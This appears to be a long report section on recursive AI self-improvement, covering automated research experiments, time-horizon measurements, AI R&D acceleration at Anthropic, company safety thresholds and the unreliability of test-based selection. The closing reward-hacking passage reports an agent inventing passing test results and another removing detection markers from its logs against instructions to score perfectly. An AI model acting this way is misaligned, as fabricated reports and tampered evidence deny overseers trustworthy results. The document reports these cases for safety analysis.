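The goal in PostTrainBench is a higher score on a known test, but developing a new model also involves questions that nobody can answer well. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents running Claude worked on one such question, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A seed improver would face this problem, since a model training a more capable successor may have to grade answers it could not have produced.

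The project had a natural scale. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the performance of the strong model after training on correct answers. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor were 60 percent and the ceiling 80 percent, recovering 23 percent of the gap would mean a result of 64.6 percent, and recovering 97 percent would mean 79.4 percent.

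Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in around a week. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 total hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with one another. But they had roughly ten times as many working hours as two people have in a normal week, so the comparison is better evidence of what agents can achieve than of how efficiently they work.

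People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases. The agents found a much better way to train the experimental models, but this method was not ready to be used for training a better Claude.

### Four rounds on a model with 30 billion weights

Shi and colleagues at Amazon tried automatic post-training at a scale where each attempt is expensive. Their agents worked on Nemotron, an open model from the chip company Nvidia, in a public competition to improve its reasoning on logic puzzles. People prepared the first version of the training code and checked that it worked. The system then ran for four rounds over several weeks without human help.

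Each round used eight identical coding agents. One repeated the standard recipe to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change. Another agent read a summary of their results and rewrote the instructions for the next round. In total, the system could explore about 28 lines of inquiry, while autoresearch had tried 700 individual changes in two days.

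| Round | Main approach | Internal score | Competition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Recipe written by people | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combining the first improvements | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Raising the internal score, especially on its weakest topic | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Changes likely to help in the competition | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final model was better than the one people had prepared. It ranked 8th of about 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026, when the best human entry scored 0.87. The system used the public leaderboard after every round to choose what to try next, so some of the gain may be specific to the leaderboard's questions. Shi and colleagues also ran only one such campaign.

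They consider the change of direction after round 3 more important than the score. The agents had found training data that raised accuracy on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but this hardly affected the competition score. When the agents reduced the amount of equation data, the internal score on those puzzles fell but the competition score did not. The agents' next instructions were therefore to look for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the competition score.

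Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. But people had already instructed it, in its permanent rules, to trust the leaderboard over the internal score and to watch the gap between them. The agents still had to work out which changes caused the gap, which is useful research, but they did not have to think of distrusting the internal score themselves.

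An earlier design resembled a human research team, with specialised agents passing unfinished work to one another. It failed because unnoticed variations accumulated and made the results impossible to compare. In the final design, every agent in every round starts from the same base model and training code, and only written advice carries over between rounds. The model from round 4 therefore does not descend from the model from round 3, whereas in a chain of successors it would.

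The researchers also ran the system on Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights. The system completed the training, but there were no human entries of that size to compare the results with, so nobody knows how good they were.

### Whether the new model takes over the research

To complete the self-improvement loop, the new model would have to do the next round of research, ideally better than its predecessor. The small models that agents train for PostTrainBench are far too weak to do this. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the improved Nemotron only solved puzzles, and the coding agents did all the research. Later Gemini models can take over the work in AlphaEvolve, but a 1 percent reduction in training time is too small to show whether they do it better as a result.

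SEAL and the system by Ishibashi and colleagues come closer, because in both, a model trained by the loop writes the next round's data or functions. Zhang and Li's weight-editing experiment also comes closer. In all three, though, the model did one narrow task inside a procedure that people had designed.

Gao and colleagues trained models in the broader skill of post-training. They turned research papers and existing benchmarks into 281 practice tasks, each with its own data and scoring program, and had stronger models work on them for up to five hours at a time. They kept 324 sessions in which the agent worked sensibly and the model it trained improved, then trained two open Qwen models to imitate those sessions.

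The larger one, with 35 billion weights, rose from 13.1 to 30.0 percent on PostTrainBench. GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 percent in the same setup. Before its training, the Qwen model improved the base model in only 11 of the 28 combinations, and it often failed in the others because its training scripts did not run. Afterwards it succeeded in 26. Many of the lessons it learned were practical, such as how to correctly set the marker that ends an answer. If that marker is set incorrectly, a newly trained model may keep writing past the end of its answer.

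Choosing the sessions carefully made a large difference. On a shorter version of the benchmark, the model scored 53.3 percent when Gao and colleagues checked both the agent's methods and its results, 30.7 percent when they checked only the methods, and 26.1 percent when they checked only the results. But few sessions on hard mathematics passed, because they rarely produced any improvement, and the Qwen model remained weak at training other models for competition mathematics.

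A model can therefore get much better at training other models. This one improved by imitating stronger models, and it trained only models with at most 4 billion weights. Gao and colleagues did not have it train its own successor, though they plan to try this after improving it further. One test would be to have it post-train a fresh copy of the Qwen model it came from and see whether that copy scores above 30.0 percent on PostTrainBench.

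## How capable the model must be for the loop to run

The same self-improvement loop can help one model and harm another. STOP improved with GPT-4 and got worse with GPT-3.5, and in one of the weight-editing experiments a large model improved itself while a smaller related model ruined itself. These results suggest a threshold of ability below which a model's edits to itself do more harm than good and above which the improvements accumulate.

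How capable the model must be for the loop to run depends on how many attempts the model gets, how well the tests catch bad edits, and whether the loop keeps old versions.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt produces a working agent that is better than its parent, and let *k* be the number of attempts each agent makes before the loop abandons it. On average, each agent then leaves this many better descendants:

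*m* = *k* × *p*

If each agent makes five attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of success, *m* is 0.5. A hundred such agents would produce about 50 better ones, those 50 would produce about 25, and the line would soon die out. If the chance is 30 percent, *m* is 1.5, so a hundred agents would produce about 150, and those would produce about 225. Mathematicians call this a branching process. The line can grow indefinitely only if *m* is above 1, which with five attempts means a success rate above 20 percent.

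Luck still matters above the threshold. At 30 percent, an agent fails all five attempts 17 percent of the time. To find the chance *q* that a line starting from one agent eventually dies out, note that each of the five attempts must either fail or start a line that itself dies out:

*q* = (0.7 + 0.3*q*)<sup>5</sup>

The solution is about 0.32, so nearly a third of these lines would end even though the average agent leaves more than one successor.

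More attempts lower the threshold. With 20 attempts instead of five, a success rate of 5 percent is enough to break even, and the model that succeeds 10 percent of the time produces two better descendants on average. A larger budget can therefore make up for some lack of ability. In an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, any working agent can become a parent again, so no line has to end while there is money for more attempts. The success rate then determines the average cost of an improvement. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost Zhang and colleagues about $350. At that price, each improvement would require an average of $3,500 in tests at a 10 percent success rate, and about $1,170 at 30 percent.

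In the example so far, the loop can recognise a better agent. Suppose instead that it accepts every edit, and that 60 percent of edits raise the agent's score by one point while the other 40 percent lower it by three. Most edits help, but the average edit lowers the score by 0.6 points. If a test rejects 60 percent of the harmful edits and 4 percent of the helpful ones, the loop keeps about 58 helpful and 16 harmful edits out of every 100, for a total gain of roughly ten points. Adding the test is therefore enough to bring the same model above the threshold.

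The chance of success will also change as the loop runs. It may fall as the agent uses up the easy improvements, or rise because a better agent writes better edits. A model could therefore start above the threshold and later drop below it.

### What it is worth to keep old versions

Some edits are worse than unhelpful, because they leave an agent that can no longer edit anything. If 95 percent of edits are safe in this sense and the loop overwrites the old version each time, the chance of surviving 20 edits is

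0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36

Even if each edit had a 99 percent chance of being safe, nearly one in five lines of successors would fail within 20 edits. If the loop keeps the old version and goes back to it after a failure, a fatal edit wastes only one attempt. With a 95 percent chance per edit, making 20 safe edits then takes about 21 attempts on average.

Success rates in real experiments have been much lower than 95 percent. In the Darwin machine's main SWE-bench run, about half of the new agents could still edit code. At that rate, a line of agents that could not return to an earlier version would survive five edits less than 4 percent of the time, yet the run more than doubled the agent's score.

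Restoring an old version works only if the loop detects the damage. If it misses one fatal edit in five, a model with 95 percent safe edits has the same long-term prospects as a model with 99 percent safe edits and no old versions to restore. Slower damage, such as a change that makes the agent slightly worse at judging its later edits, is harder to detect.

### One threshold or several

Writing code, running experiments and deciding which problems matter are different skills, so a model may be good enough at one long before it is good enough at the others. Anthropic compares them to the stages of an engineer's career. A new employee gets a specific task, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out how to reach it. The most senior people decide what the team should build next.

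Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude could work out how to solve a vaguely described engineering problem, and could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. It said Claude was still much worse than people at choosing goals.

A seed improver needs fewer of these skills when people have already made some of the decisions for it. In the Darwin machine, people had chosen the benchmark, so the agents only had to write code that raised the score. An agent in autoresearch must also devise and run experiments, but it still has a single number to improve. Developing a successor to a leading model involves many goals that compete for the same compute, and no single score can rank them. A model without good judgement would need people to decide which goals to pursue first.

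A loop that includes people can still run fast. In its review of the risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, METR (2026) said the report's overall argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses no threshold and counts any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development as automation. According to CSET, some observers see such use as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

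### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work a model can do by itself. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so it measures difficulty, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

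METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled people to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and checks for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve that gives the chance of success, *P*, on a task that takes a person time *t*:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

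Here *h* is the 50 percent time horizon and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon has grown quickly. Anthropic lists about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. It says the horizon has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is about the longest its tasks can reliably measure. METR's page was last updated on 8 May 2026, so it has no figures for the newer Claude and GPT models.

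A 50 percent success rate is low for an agent that has to complete many tasks in a row. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which is always shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes it as more useful for deciding how much work to give an agent without review. For Mythos Preview it is about four hours. A curve with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of four hours has *b* = 1 and implies a 20 percent chance of success on a task that takes a person 64 hours. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time would complete ten tasks in a row only 11 percent of the time, so even at this level the loop needs tests and old versions to return to.

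METR (2026) notes that the true value could typically be half or twice the published estimate. Horizons vary far more between subjects. Those for mathematics are similar to those for software, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Even within METR's own tasks, length only partly determines difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

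METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. They have clear instructions and a result that a program can check, and the people who set the human times start without background knowledge, as a new employee would. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares horizons of this kind with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their staff's use of AI. On real tasks, models reached 80 percent success only on work that takes a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam raised the OpenAI figure from the published number to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools.

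These times are 33 and 41 times shorter than the horizons predicted from the models' general test scores. This is partly because someone who already knows a project may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, so the same task counts as much shorter. Even if that accounted for a factor of ten, a gap of three to four times would remain.

The relevant figure for a seed improver depends on the job. Editing a small scaffold with automatic tests resembles METR's tasks. Developing a large new model inside a company is more like the work in Naam's data, so a long time horizon is weaker evidence that an agent could do it.

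### How much of the work Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main code base in May 2026, up from the low single digits before it released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 percent or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines without considering their quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculates from the figure that if each line is as good as before and no wordier, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of an Anthropic researcher (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality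 is also uncertain, since many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by the middle of 2026.

The share of code is weak evidence of whether Claude could work alone, because engineers still choose the goals and review the results. The success rate of Claude Code sessions is better evidence. Anthropic counts a session as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate was 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while a person would normally need two or three days.

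Another Claude model classifies whether each session succeeded, so these rates depend on its judgement. They also cover only the tasks people chose to give Claude, and employees may have given it harder ones as it improved.

A third measure, the R&D Automation Index, rates AI research and development work from AL0 to AL5 according to how much of it the AI does by itself. By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, includes the 26 percent figure in a critic's list of reasons to doubt the company's caution. People supervised the work that Claude led, and Claude was not rated fully autonomous in any area. Claude also produced the ratings, so any tendency to exaggerate its own role would raise the figure.

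### Tests of research judgement

Judgement is harder to measure than coding, because nobody knows how the experiments a researcher rejected would have turned out. Anthropic partly got around this by studying sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session off course. It gave various Claude models only the work up to each moment and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

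The best model in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time. But this test covered only moments when the researcher had made a mistake, which favors the model because almost any sensible alternative may look better than a known mistake. Anthropic therefore repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong. On those, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

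Some arithmetic shows how far this is from replacing the researcher. Suppose every decision were like those in one of the two sets, and let *w* be the share at which the researcher was about to go off course. The model would then make the better choice in this share of all decisions:

0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*)

This reaches one half only when *w* is 0.68, so the model would come out ahead only if researchers were going wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions. The threshold is only a rough guide, because real sessions also contain many ordinary decisions that belong in neither set.

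The model could still be useful as an adviser. If a researcher could tell when its suggestion was better than their own, the two together would do better than either alone. In this form of the loop, a person still does part of the judging.

The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence of progress, because both models faced the same 129 situations. Anthropic calls it an early signal that models are improving at the kinds of decisions research depends on. It also accepts that today's training methods may never produce good judgement about which problems to work on.

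Anthropic argues that this would not stop AI from speeding up its own development. Major new ideas in AI arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If people only had to set the direction, each person could direct far more work. This is a good argument that progress can accelerate without a model that has excellent judgement, though Anthropic concedes that people would remain part of the loop.

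### How much faster the research goes

The combined effect of these skills should be visible in how fast new models improve. Anthropic invited METR to measure this, and four METR researchers spent 11 weeks with the company between August and October 2026. They saw internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. The public version kept the highest-level conclusions, which thezvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

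METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The most precise evidence it could publish was Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

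Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI use, again with great uncertainty. If one simply takes 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the speed to about 1.7 times the old rate.

Employees told METR that AI mainly helped people do the research and made few fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that these would soon matter more. The doubling would therefore be an example of the large acceleration, well before full automation, that METR had warned about in its earlier review.

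The employees' own estimates were much higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. In informal polls in October, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. People had answered without much thought, and a faster employee, who may still have to wait for compute or a colleague's review, does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

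Anthropic's published estimates had been lower than METR's. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and that for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. According to an Anthropic risk report described in San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*, Claude wrote a very important part of the company's production code but could not yet double the pace of AI progress by itself. METR read both the public and private versions of the company's August 2026 risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

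The redactions leave outsiders little to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much", and notes that METR depends on the company's cooperation for access. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

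The acceleration may also have other causes. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but training compute is only one of the inputs a company can buy. METR also acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. It acknowledged too that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

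### Company thresholds for self-improvement

The largest AI companies set thresholds for self-improvement in their safety policies. These thresholds concern the speed of a company's research or the work a model can do, because either could create risks that existing safeguards were not designed for. Unlike the threshold at the start of this section, they do not mark the point at which a loop can keep going.

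Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, the July 2026 version has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate that it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

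In the week METR published its report, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the public report that the company had already crossed it.

The published numbers make that plausible but not certain. The confidence interval for the index runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes values below and above two. The policy also compares current progress with the fastest earlier rate, while METR compared it with the rate over a longer period. If Anthropic had an especially fast stretch before AI contributed much, the policy's ratio would be lower than METR's.

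Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop development. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes how version 3.0, which the July version replaced, was supposed to work. Anthropic would publish a risk report every three to six months and maintain a plan for improving safety. Its chief executive, its board and some other overseers could veto major advances in capability. The company could also change the policy at any time, so Mowshowitz calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. The critic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says that version 3 dropped an earlier promise to slow down or stop, even if Anthropic did so alone, if it could not show that the risks were acceptable.

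The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security. A model reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of this would be an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has defined adequate safeguards.

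So a company could meet Anthropic's condition of doubled progress and still be far from the fivefold speed in OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's High level has no condition on overall speed, because it describes the help each researcher gets.

GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest large model, is the first the company has released publicly with a High rating for self-improvement. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level, according to the safety documentation that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards so far to both models and increased its monitoring. Mowshowitz approves of the company's openness about the rating but doubts that the measures would be enough in a serious case.

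The two models received different ratings even though they are almost equally good at some kinds of programming. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost. One benchmark is weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that the ability to write code and the ability to advance AI research have separate thresholds. Sol might even be the better choice for a seed improver, since it could make about five attempts for the price of one by Astra.

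The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also separates acceleration from automation. A model reaches the first of two levels when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second when it could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a similar total cost. The framework calls for stronger security at both levels and requires a review of the safety case before Google uses such a model widely inside the company, since a model that helps build its successor could do harm without being released to the public.

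## Accepting a change because it passes tests

A self-improvement loop needs a way to select which changes to keep. Nearly every system built so far relies on test scores, whereas the original Gödel machine required a proof that a change would help. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, consider such proofs impossible in practice. Even an addition that seems obvious, such as a tool for running tests, may help a coding agent in one setup and hinder it in another. The effect depends on the model's training and the task, so people find out by trying it.

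A good score should mean that the new version will also do well on tasks outside the test. If the new version will write the next change, the score should also mean that it will write a good one, but tests measure that ability only indirectly. An edit that makes an agent give up sooner might raise its score on short exercises but leave it unable to rewrite a large program. The Huxley-Gödel Machine tries to correct this mismatch between score and ability, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) notes.

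### When most proposals are bad

Suppose a loop proposes 1,000 changes, of which 100 are real improvements. Its tests pass 90 percent of the improvements and 10 percent of the other 900 changes, so the loop accepts 90 of each. Half of the changes it accepts are useless or harmful, even though the tests classified 90 percent of the proposals correctly.

In general, if *b* is the share of proposals that are improvements, *g* the share of improvements that pass, and *f* the share of other changes that pass, then

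share of accepted changes that are improvements = *bg* / (*bg* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Tests that passed every good change would raise the share of accepted changes that are improvements only from 50 to 53 percent. Tests that passed 1 percent of the bad changes instead of 10 would raise it to 91 percent. Adding a second test with the same error rates would leave 81 improvements and 9 bad changes, but only if the two tests make independent mistakes. If they miss the same faults, the same 90 bad changes pass both.

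The share of accepted changes that are improvements also falls as good proposals become rarer. If only 1 percent of the proposals are improvements, the original tests accept 9 of them along with 99 other changes. Good proposals may become rare early in a run. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and found that most proposals after the first were harmful.

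### Picking the luckiest agent

An agent that solves half of its tasks will not score exactly 50 percent every time. With 60 tasks, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance variation, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065

or about 6.5 points. Now suppose a loop builds 80 agents that are all equally good. On average, the luckiest of them will score about 2.4 standard errors above its true ability, which is 16 points. The loop would appear to have raised the score from 50 to 66 percent without improving anything. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

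The calculation assumes that each agent has an even chance on each task. If the agents always solved the same 30 tasks and never the others, their scores would not differ. Real agents fall between these extremes, so chance usually affects comparisons on a fixed set of tasks somewhat less than calculated.

Luck also makes the rule of keeping any child that scores higher than its parent less reliable. Under the same assumptions, a child that is only as good as its parent will score higher about 46 percent of the time, and a child that is truly five points better will do so only about 68 percent of the time. If one child in ten is better by this much and the rest are as good as their parents, only about one accepted child in seven is actually better. The rule may also reject better children when the parent's own score was lucky.

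Luck cannot explain the Darwin machine's rise from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench. The best agents were tested on 200 tasks, and the best of 80 equally good agents would gain less than nine points by chance on a test that size. But part of the gain on Polyglot disappeared on a larger test. The best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7 percent on all 225, although the starting agent did about equally well on both sets. The full set includes those 50, so if the agent still solved 38 percent of them, it solved only about 29 percent of the other 175. Fu and colleagues saw a similar drop with Qwen3-Coder-30B, from 38 to 31.1 percent.

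Hu and Tang measured the effect by also scoring every candidate on 600 questions not used for selection. When the loop chose between candidates using 16 questions, its final score was 13 to 20 points too high. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points too high.

### What more testing repairs

The table compares three remedies, using the Darwin machine's cost of about $350 to test one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks.

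| Remedy | What it repairs | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the winner on 60 new tasks | The winner's inflated score | A standard error of about 6.5 points, and perhaps the wrong winner | $350 once |
| Run the same 60 tasks four times | Half of the variation between runs | Changes that help only on those 60 tasks | $1,400 per agent |
| Use 240 tasks | Half of the variation from both the runs and the choice of tasks | Faults that the tasks have in common | $1,400 per agent |

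For 80 agents, either of the last two would cost $112,000 instead of $28,000. Even with 240 tasks, luck would still add about eight points to the best score. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 2,500 tasks, or about $14,600 per agent, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks.

A final test on new tasks takes much less computation. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about six points. Using more questions to choose between versions during the search led to larger real gains on TREC, a benchmark of sorting questions by type, but not on the math problems of GSM8K. Over a whole run, none of the more careful acceptance rules they tried did better than keeping the version with the higher score.

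A held-out test reliably measures an agent's ability only if it wasn't used to select that agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes AIDE², a system that keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. Hiding the tasks makes it harder for the agent to write code specifically for them. But if the same hidden tasks are used to choose between agents in every round, the loop will gradually select agents that happen to do well on them, and its designers will need new tasks to measure the final agent's ability.

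### Tests that give the wrong answer every time

More runs average out luck, but a faulty test gives the same wrong result each time. SWE-bench uses tests that developers wrote to check their own fix for each problem, so the tests may miss mistakes in a different fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that changed with the original fix, so a patch can break something else and still pass.

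*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so it passed 25 patches that would fail if the password were a number.

Yu and colleagues looked for such gaps by having a language model write new tests for the code around each fix. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and further tests to reject them. The 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which put it in fifth place, and the runner-up took the lead with 65.4 percent. A loop that chose its next parent by the original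 scores would have picked the agent that ranked fifth on the stronger tests.

Some of the new tests were instead too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the researchers inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found 53 with new tests that required particular details of the original fix. They revised or removed those tests. Weak tests were already a known problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a 2025 audit had found 345 wrong patches that counted as passing.

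Incorrect changes that pass the tests limit what an agent can achieve by trying again. Suppose 20 percent of its attempts are correct, 10 percent are wrong but pass, and 70 percent fail. If it keeps trying until an attempt passes, that attempt will be correct only two thirds of the time, no matter how many attempts the agent is allowed. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a test for a program that was supposed to solve equations from physics. The test checked whether the output had the specified form, so a program could get full marks without solving any equations.

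The same faults can affect a successor model's training, because the tests then determine what training rewards. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) counted 484 wrong patches that passed the tests in a set of training tasks. Additional tests rejected 264 of them. Many of the other tasks were hard to repair because nearly all their passing patches were wrong, which left no correct alternatives for checking that a new test was fair.

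Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent. One test required a function whose name appeared nowhere in the task description. The 59.4 percent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 had struggled with. But it amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, which is at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

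OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. This makes the scores in Ren, Rong and colleagues' experiments hard to interpret. The Huxley machine reached 88.3 percent on 60 tasks from Pro. If those 60 tasks were typical, about 18 were broken, and the agents must have passed at least 11 of those. Some broken tasks accept incomplete work and others may reward an agent for guessing a detail that the description left out, neither of which would make the agent better at editing itself.

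### Answers in the training data

A model can pass a test because it has seen the answer. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about SWE-bench Verified. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task from the identification number alone. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had added it.

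If the model is frozen, parent and child both benefit from any test answers in its training data, so comparing them is still fairly safe. But a new model may have trained on more recent data that contains more of the answers, and a loop could treat the resulting higher score as evidence of greater ability. A successor model therefore needs tests whose answers were not public when its training data was collected.

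Answers can also leak through the working environment. The company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after it found that some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. An agent with a new search tool might score higher only because the tool finds these solutions.

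### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the designer of the scoring did not intend. It can happen without intent to cheat. For example, the scoring bug in STOP could reward a program that accidentally returned its answers in the wrong shape.

Zhang and colleagues report a clear example from the Darwin machine. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's conversations became very long, it sometimes wrote text that looked like passing test results, although it had run nothing. The researchers used the Darwin machine to look for a version of the agent that no longer did this. They had the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool, and the agent lost points from a perfect score of 2.0.

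One agent reached 1.67 legitimately. The changes in its lineage improved the record of real tool use and included various remedies, such as deleting invented results from the model's text. Another agent reached 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector had nothing to find even though the model could still invent results. A loop that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have kept this one instead of the first.

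The agent could not access the scoring code, which the researchers had hidden because they saw more cheating when agents could read it. But the score depended on a log that the agent's own code wrote. Designers therefore have to protect the grader's evidence as well as its code, for example by having the sandbox record each command.

Loops can also damage qualities that the score doesn't measure. If removing a security check makes an agent faster and no test covers security, the change may look like an improvement. Zhang and colleagues warn that a loop could amplify such problems over many generations, although they found no harmful behaviour in their own agents.

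### How cheating spreads

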